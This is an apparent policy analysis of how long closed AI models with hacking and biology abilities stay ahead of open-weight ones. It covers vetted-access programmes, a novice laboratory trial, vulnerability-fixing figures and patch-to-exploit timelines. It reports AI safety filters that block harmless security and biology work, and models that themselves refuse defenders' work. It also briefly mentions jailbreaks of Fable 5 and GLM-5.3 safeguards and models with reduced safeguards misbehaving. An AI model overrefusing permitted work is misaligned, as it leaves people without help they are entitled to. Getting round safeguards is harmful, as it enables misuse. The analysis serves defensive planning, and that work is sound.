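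The lag in biology could also differ from the general one. Much biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use, which should keep the lag short on exam questions. But laboratory work is slow and hard to check automatically, so the reinforcement learning that helped Z.ai catch up in hacking may be less useful for teaching open-weight models to guide lab work. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data.

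Some specialised biological tools may have no lag, because academics publish them openly from the start. For *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) interviewed Steph Guerra, lead author of a report from the research organisation RAND. Guerra is more concerned about open biological tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones, because access to those is already restricted.

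As in hacking, safeguards can make the strongest closed model less useful to an attacker than a weaker open-weight one. Anthropic offers its strongest model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with biology filters, and lets vetted researchers apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In August 2026 it loosened Fable 5's filters because they were stopping too much harmless work. The change cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, but Anthropic still barred fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

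Anthropic can also monitor use, which isn't possible once people run a model on their own machines. In September, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them voluntarily.

### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

We can know what a model can answer without knowing what a novice can do with those answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, provides the best public evidence on what novices can do. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience; 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stood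 in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had switched off the models' safety filters.

Four people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

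Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely provided a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with none. Participants with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so the models seem to have helped people make progress but not to have helped many more of them finish.

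Models that beat experts on written tests did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. The beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong, and the models made frequent mistakes on one of the more technical tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text doesn't.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference to whether people finished the core tasks. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it.

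Participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 crossed the lower threshold, but the models had no large measured effect on novices. This suggests that Anthropic's classification was cautious, though the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, which might still matter when many people try.

The trial is reasonable evidence about open-weight models up to roughly the level of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. That model scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index as GPT-5, which was probably the strongest model in the trial, although participants had it for only the last two weeks. Kimi K3 scored seven points higher than GPT-5, though, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. People have also become more used to working with AI.

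The trial also did not include trained biologists, who can spot bad advice and ask better questions. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers, not beginners. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

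### Do a few months matter when defences take years?

In hacking, a software company can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days. The main defences against biological attacks take much longer.

Companies that make DNA to order can vet their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The American government first issued voluntary guidance on this screening in 2010. In September 2026, Gounder still found gaps in it. The software can improve quickly, but the protection depends on nearly every supplier taking part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't.

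Disease surveillance can find an outbreak sooner, which gives everyone more time to respond. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national system for monitoring wastewater in September 2020. Two years later, it still covered less than half the population.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Eleven months was a record, and the work drew on years of research into related viruses. Production and delivery took longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

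**Stockpiles.** Masks and other protective equipment work against many diseases, so governments can buy them before they know what the threat is. If they wait until an outbreak, everyone tries to buy at once. Shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic were so severe that American regulators allowed hospitals to decontaminate and reuse disposable N95 masks until June 2021.

A lag of four to ten months is too short to build most of these from nothing. How much it helps depends on how much work is left when the closed model appears. Suppose a country needs *R* more months to finish its defences and the lag is *L* months. It is exposed for

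max(0, *R* − *L*)

months. With a lag of six months, a country that still needs four years is exposed for 42 months instead of 48, so the lag removes only an eighth of the danger period. A country that needs one more year has its exposure halved, and one that needs six months avoids it entirely.

In practice, even an unfinished programme offers some protection, because each additional screened supplier or stockpiled mask helps. Attackers would also need time to obtain equipment and learn to use it, and the laboratory trial suggests that these steps would stop most novices.

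Governments can start on these defences without access to the newest AI model, unlike a software company waiting to learn about a particular flaw. The time between the first closed models to cross the lower threshold and comparable open-weight ones has probably already passed. Any work governments do before a closed model crosses the higher threshold reduces *R*. Guerra told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her report for RAND proposes nine measures that should reinforce one another, from controlling access to the most sensitive biological data to preparing public health systems well enough to deter an attack.

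## What have defenders done with early access?

Companies with early access to the strongest hacking models found vulnerabilities much faster than before, and some fixed hundreds in their own code within weeks. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, have fixed only a small share of what the models found. Most other defenders had to wait or make do with filtered versions.

### Who gets access

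Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filters on the public version block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, but also ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, and many that are probably innocent. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked requests instead. Security teams that use Fable 5 may therefore not get its help with the work where they need it most.

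OpenAI gives vetted access through a programme called Daybreak, which is open to individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), applicants verify their identity, make legal declarations about how they will use the model, and accept monitoring. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

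Daybreak has two tiers. "Blue" gives access to OpenAI's general models without the usual filters on security requests. "Red" adds models trained for security work, starting in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and only 2.0% through Blue, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

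GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test of building exploits, but Sol did better on another and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Red users mainly gained a model that would not refuse the work.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, was a bigger advance. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first offered it only to selected Red customers.

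### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published an unusually detailed account of its work with Mythos Preview. The work began in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used it to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

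Mozilla then built its own system for running such searches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that many copies of a model work in parallel, each looking for flaws in a particular file. The model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw to filter out those it can't reproduce. Mozilla connected the system to its normal process for removing duplicates, assigning engineers and shipping fixes. When it got Mythos Preview, it only had to swap in the new model.

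In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares this with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's chart is consistent with that, showing 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026.

Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed in April, and the fixes for all 271 shipped in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. Including its share of those 111, Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the total.

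These figures don't isolate the effect of early access. Mozilla credits the jump to its improved search system as well as to better models, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla also doesn't check whether an attacker could use each bug. It rates severity largely by how the program crashes, and attackers usually need to combine several bugs to get past Firefox's layers of protection. Even so, a small team could hardly have matched the result, with or without Mythos Preview.

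Firefox still had serious vulnerabilities after hundreds of bugs were fixed. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown ones that Mozilla classed as high-severity, according to Bot Mutiny. Some may have been in code written since April. Changes to Firefox's design may protect it for longer than individual fixes do. Mozilla's logs showed the AI models repeatedly trying to break out of the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by a route that outside researchers had used before. Mozilla had already blocked that route with a single design change, and every attempt failed.

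### From found to fixed

Six weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high-severity or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those categories. Anthropic did not give a total for how many the partners had fixed, but the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, a sign of faster repair.

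The best public figures cover a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. Claude lists suspected flaws, and outside security firms try to reproduce them, reassess their severity and check whether someone has already fixed them. Anthropic or one of the firms then reports the real flaws to the project's maintainers, who write and publish the fixes. The table combines Anthropic's May report with its 2 November figures, which come partly from Anthropic (2026) and partly from Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

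| Stage | May, rated high or critical by Claude | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | about 6,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 629 |

Human reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the May findings as high-severity or critical. The May figures for reported and fixed flaws use human ratings where they exist. Some flaws were reported without review because maintainers can ask for Anthropic's raw findings.

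Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public. It also thought its count missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Severe flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

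The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since September. Cornelißen attributes the gap between this figure and Anthropic's total of 629 to different counting methods. VulnCheck counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which a project has published a fix, even if the maintainers never replied to the report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded 421 fixes on that broader count in September, so the total rose by 208 in two months.

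Garrity's figures also imply that maintainers had received only about 2,500 reports by then, so about half of November's total of 5,087 were recent. This partly explains why the share fixed had not risen. The broader count better measures how much safer the software has become, but it still covers less than 2% of what Claude found.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% confirmed as real applies only to the sixth of findings that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high-severity or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, according to Garrity. In May, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. After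 hours of checking, they concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that it was low-severity. Of 34 later reports that curl has published, its maintainers rejected 19 and confirmed six, all low-severity. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison, but maintainers have to spend time even on the reports they reject.

Projects seem to fix more of the flaws reported to them when the reports include patches. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, has experts check findings and test fixes before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. That is about one accepted fix for every four findings, compared with one for every 60 in Anthropic's scan. The two programmes differ in scale and in which projects they cover, so this comparison exaggerates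 the benefit of supplying patches, but it is plausible that patches help.

Companies have an even easier time fixing their own code, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to look at a report first. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Early access has greatly cut the time defenders need to find flaws, so most of their time now goes to checking the flaws and building fixes. After publishing a fix, they still have to get users to install it.

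### The order that cut off foreign users

Early access can also end without warning. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone while keeping its other models available.

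The government has not published the order. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

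Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export control law because it restricted the use of a model rather than the transfer of technology.

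The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more programming requests that were harmless, so ordinary users were still affected after the order ended.

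Defenders abroad lost the most time. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international partners, who had by then gone at least 18 days without it. 148 days after Mythos 5 came out, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests. The suspension therefore took up at least 12% of the time these partners had before attackers could download a comparable model.

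American defenders also had difficulties, because many employ foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to keep foreign employees and contractors from using such models even indirectly, for example through internal tools that automatically send requests to the models. And if a foreign company can't check its software for flaws, its American customers remain exposed.

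### Who decides which defenders come first?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

The objection has merit because the companies choose whose software gets checked first. A large bank in Glasswing can search its systems with the best model available, while a town council or a small software company has to wait, even though it may have older systems and fewer people to defend them. The public versions are only a partial substitute. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. The companies also don't answer to the people they leave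 out, and a government can change the list overnight, as the Commerce order showed.

Anthropic's main reply is that wider release would have been worse. In May, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without them would let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. It also argues that early access benefits more than its partners, because fixing software used by billions of people protects all of them. Publicly available models can already find many flaws, and Anthropic has released tools to help other organisations use those models.

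OpenAI puts more weight on widening access. It has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. But *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with a small number of approved customers because of concern about what attackers could do with it. Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners to test before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So all three companies accept that some defenders should get access first, but they disagree about how long the others should wait.

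The reply about shared benefits works well for products like Firefox, because a small hospital that uses the browser gets Mozilla's fixes without using Mythos Preview itself. Z.ai's objection is strongest for software that only a few organisations use and for insecurely configured networks. The reply works badly in those cases because Glasswing partners are unlikely to look at either.

It is weaker for volunteer maintainers, who most urgently need time. Many already receive more reports than they can handle, and curl now takes reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it gets so many. Letting everyone search open-source code with a stronger model would probably add to the number of reports. Maintainers need access to the model, but they also need help checking reports and fixing flaws. They may soon be under more pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than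 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, before it publishes details of severe flaws.

### Did restriction keep the capability from attackers?

Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept it off the open market, but that doesn't prove attackers had no access to it. Anyone who stole the model or took over a partner's account would have good reason to hide it, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that neither had happened.

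The clearest evidence concerns the filters on Fable 5, because outsiders could test them. Amazon's bypass showed that the filters could fail, but it worked only for a narrow kind of request and gave access to no abilities that weaker models lacked. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. CAISI had tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. But Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it relies on monitoring to catch what the filters miss.

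Monitoring has its own drawback for defenders. To investigate bypasses, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which some organisations with sensitive data would find hard to accept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that monitors for misuse automatically without keeping their data.

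Vetting users doesn't prevent harm caused by the model itself. OpenAI's models were involved in the breach at Hugging Face, though OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not one of them. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm by misbehaving as well as by being misused. It advises Daybreak users to run them in isolated environments and have a separate system review risky actions before they are carried out.

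Attacks on the flaws that Claude found provide only indirect evidence. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That is reassuring about those flaws, but an attacker with secret access to a Mythos model would probably use it to find unreported ones.

The restriction also covered only part of what attackers could use. GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was also good at building exploits, though weaker, and older models could already find many simpler flaws. The restriction most plausibly denied ordinary criminals the ability to build difficult exploits reliably and without expert help, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

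## Is the head start long enough for fixes to reach users?

The head start was long enough for software that updates itself, such as Firefox, and for companies that install updates quickly. It was too short for most of the flaws Claude found in open-source software, because maintainers had not fixed them by the time attackers could download a model of similar ability. Owners of factory and hospital equipment often can't install a fix within months even when one exists.

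### The 143 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days later. This gap is the best test of the time condition so far, because Mythos Preview brought a large jump in ability on a known date. In one Anthropic experiment, Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

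GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score at building exploits, though it completed only a third as many attacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider the two similar enough to say that comparable models "have now arrived". They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a closer match, and counting to the release of its weights by Moonshot on 4 November gives 211 days. However, the evidence that it rivals a Mythos model comes from attacks on simulated networks, which test a different skill.

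*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions tests over the month before the announcement, so Anthropic had the model at least about 170 days before GLM-5.3's release. The extra month helped only defenders whose flaws Anthropic reported during that time. A software maker that received a report in early March had nearly six months to act, while a Glasswing partner that first used the model in April had less than five.

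Most defenders had far less time. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, went on sale on 9 June, 80 days before GLM-5.3's release. The American government's order then made it unavailable for 19 of those days, leaving 61. Even when it was available, its filters blocked requests to find vulnerabilities. These defenders could use weaker models in the meantime, but they had at most a two-month head start with the ability that set Mythos Preview apart.

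### From a suspected flaw to a finished fix

In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, checking flaws now takes much longer than finding them. At the average pace since April, people would need nearly three more years to check the rest of Claude's findings, even if it found nothing new.

Repair is even slower. Anthropic reported in May that severe flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, but that average excludes flaws that were still unfixed, which are likely to take longer. At their average pace since April, maintainers would need about four years to fix the remaining flaws that have already been reported to them.

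Disclosure rules usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, which leaves little of the 143-day head start for users to install the fix. If Anthropic had found and reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers had used all 90 days, users would have had 53 days to install the fix before GLM-5.3 came out. If checking the flaw had taken a month first, they would have had about 23 days.

A finished fix may also have to wait for a release. Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so one that just misses the date can wait up to five weeks, though urgent fixes can go out at any time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026. The median fix was visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before the corrected browser came out.

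### Getting the fix installed

Browsers are close to the best case for getting fixes to users. Firefox downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Many devices get updates far more slowly. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports particular concern at Epoch AI about routers and phones.

| Software | Time for a published fix to reach users | Source |
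|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Median of 19 days until release, then a restart | Xiao and colleagues |
| Firefox and Chrome, with weekly updates | Up to 7 days if the fix makes the next release, then a restart | Ament and colleagues |
| Company computers on Windows Autopatch | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, forced restart on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Typical company software | Many weeks or months | Xiao and colleagues |
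| Routers and phones | Often weeks or months | Cornelißen |
| Industrial and medical equipment | Often not until planned maintenance | Xiao and colleagues |

Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, probably installs them faster than most companies do on their own. Slower updates can leave computers exposed to attack, as happened with WannaCry in 2017. It spread through a Windows flaw 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix, and enough computers were still unprotected for it to cause a worldwide crisis.

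By the end of April, Mozilla had shipped fixes for the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, so users had about 120 days to install them by restarting their browsers. Some people will still have been running an old version in August. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, because some users are slow to update. But for these bugs, the head start was long enough for nearly all Firefox users.

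For a flaw in Windows, whether a company benefits from the head start depends on how quickly it installs updates. Suppose Microsoft needs two weeks to write the fix, the fix waits the full five weeks for a release, and the company installs it in 11 days. Those steps take 60 days, which leaves 83 days of the head start for finding and checking the flaw. If the company takes 90 days to install updates, the total rises to 139 days, and Microsoft has only four days to find and check the flaw.

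Factories, power companies and hospitals have more trouble installing fixes, because they may be able to update a machine only when it is out of service, and some devices accept software only from the manufacturer. A plant that stops once a year for maintenance could wait up to a year for a fix, longer than any recent estimate of the lag. Forescout, a security company that sells tools for monitoring industrial, medical and internet-connected devices, says these devices are often unmanaged and unpatched. Forescout has a commercial interest in the problem, but Xiao and colleagues also single out these devices as slow or difficult to update.

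A September 2026 post on the blog jyn.dev argues that installing fixes has become the hard part. Critical systems often need a site visit or a staged update that avoids downtime. The post also points out that fixing Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. Microsoft ended regular support for it in 2023, so its users may have no new fix to install unless they pay for extended support.

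### Published fixes show attackers where to look

Publishing a fix creates a new danger, even for a company that receives it on time. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw the fix repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

This work used to be slow and require rare expertise, which gave defenders time. In 2020, the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after disclosure and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks.

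Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models recent patches and measured how many they could turn into exploits. Mythos Preview produced 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and 8 from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The first Firefox exploit took less than an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Users would have waited another 18 days for the corrected browser. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

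Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse. The best, Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows ones. This matters for the 143-day calculation because it suggests few attackers could have automated this work before models like Mythos Preview became available.

The results overstate the danger in some ways. The Firefox exploits attacked the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, without the full browser's other protections. The Windows exploits gave complete control of a computer only to someone who already had a limited account on it. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

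The Windows results also cast doubt on how companies choose which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Microsoft based its ratings on what human attackers could do, so a company that delays fixes for low-rated flaws may leave open one that AI can exploit.

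### An open-weight model does the same

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3 and the complete Firefox browser. Ament and colleagues report that the model produced working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on an affected user's computer, including saved passwords. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and all finished within the 48 hours allowed. Neither the hosting companies' safeguards nor Z.ai's stopped the work.

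The $1,000 price covers only the successful attack on each version. With preparation and early tests, the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, so a beginner couldn't get the same result for $1,000. But someone who had done the preparation could reuse it, so the lower figure is the better guide to the cost of repeated attacks.

To attack the newest versions, GLM-5.3 needed both a published fix and a flaw that nobody had made public, which it found by itself. Mozilla repaired that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome, without success. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

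Together, the two studies show that a downloadable model had this ability within months of a closed one. Epoch AI's test was harder in one important way, because GLM-5.3 had to get through the whole browser. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same to programs whose source code is private, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

A simple calculation shows who loses most. If users install a fix *g* days after it becomes public and attackers need *e* days to build an exploit, users are exposed for

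max(0, *g* − *e*)

days. When an exploit took 30 days, a user who updated after 19 was safe. If it takes two days, the same user is exposed for 17. A company that needs 60 days used to be exposed for 30 and is now exposed for 58. Both are worse off, but people who update fairly quickly have lost protection that they used to have in full.

Weekly updates cut much of the time that users are exposed. A browser fix that goes into the next weekly release waits at most seven days. If an exploit takes two days to develop, users who restart promptly are exposed for at most five. Firefox and Chrome both now update every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, because their own attacks took less than two days and a real attacker might be quicker.

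The patch gap also makes the end of a head start more dangerous for people who are slow to update. Defenders who use early access well will publish many fixes, and each fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. On 28 August, people who had installed the spring's fixes were better protected than before, but those who hadn't were running software with hundreds of flaws that the fixes had pointed to publicly. Leaving the flaws unfixed would still have been worse, since models can find many of them without that help.

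### How long could the dangerous period last?

Anthropic's deputy security chief expected open-weight models to catch up in 7 to 10 months, followed by about 18 hard months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, they would catch up between November 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 came more than two months before that range began. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights arrived almost exactly seven months after the announcement, so the forecast was more accurate if GLM-5.3 was not yet a true match.

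Eighteen months after GLM-5.3's release is February 2028. That could be enough time for software that its maker still maintains and updates automatically. It looks optimistic for open-source projects, because checking Claude's existing findings would take until 2029 at the average pace so far. To finish in time, reviewers would have to work about twice as fast, and maintainers would have to speed up even more. Eighteen months is too short for equipment that stays in service for decades.

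OpenAI argues for giving more defenders access quickly because they have only a limited "defender's window" before attackers catch up. This is consistent with Anthropic's forecast, which is that defenders will struggle for 18 months after that. A longer window would leave less work for those months only if defenders can install fixes during it.

A third forecast comes from the post on jyn.dev, whose author expects a GLM model as strong as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027, and a high risk of successful attacks on infrastructure when it arrives. But the author also thinks GLM models usually trail American ones by three to six months. GPT-6 Astra was already out in September 2026, so that lag would bring an equally strong open-weight model by March 2027. Defenders who plan around a full year may have only half the time they expect.

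Developers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws. This weakens the more hopeful view that defenders will win in the long run because a program contains a finite number of flaws. If a program never changed, AI could help defenders find and fix nearly all of its flaws, leaving attackers little to use.

Suppose developers add *b* exploitable flaws a month, and defenders find and remove a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws then settles at

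*b* / *r*.

If a program gains 10 new flaws a month and developers remove 5% of its existing flaws each month, it settles at 200 flaws. If AI raises the share removed to 50%, it settles at 20. That is a large gain for defenders, although an attacker may need only one or two. But if AI also lets developers write code ten times as fast without making it any safer, the program gains 100 new flaws a month and the total returns to 200.

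The hopeful view depends on whether AI improves repair faster than it adds new flaws. The evidence from Firefox only partly supports that view, since GPT-6 Cyber still found serious flaws in the browser months after Mozilla's April fixes. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to write software with fewer bugs, for example by rewriting critical parts in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

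Even a perfect program protects only those who install it. An old pump controller that is never updated keeps every flaw it shipped with, even if the number of flaws is finite. The optimists may well be right about well-maintained software within a few years, but equipment that nobody updates will get more dangerous as downloadable models improve.

### Encryption takes years to replace

Some weaknesses are in a shared standard, so one company can't fix them alone. Encryption is the clearest example, and AI systems produced new results about it in late 2026.

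On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that cryptographers designed to withstand such computers. The other three support the security of this type of encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). A panel of cryptographers calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, which no computer could ever carry out. They also found that it gives ordinary computers no new way to attack the standards.

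ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually together with an older method that today's computers still can't break. Anthropic's published attack therefore concerns systems in use, but it doesn't endanger them in practice. The worry is that researchers or other AI models will make the attack more efficient.

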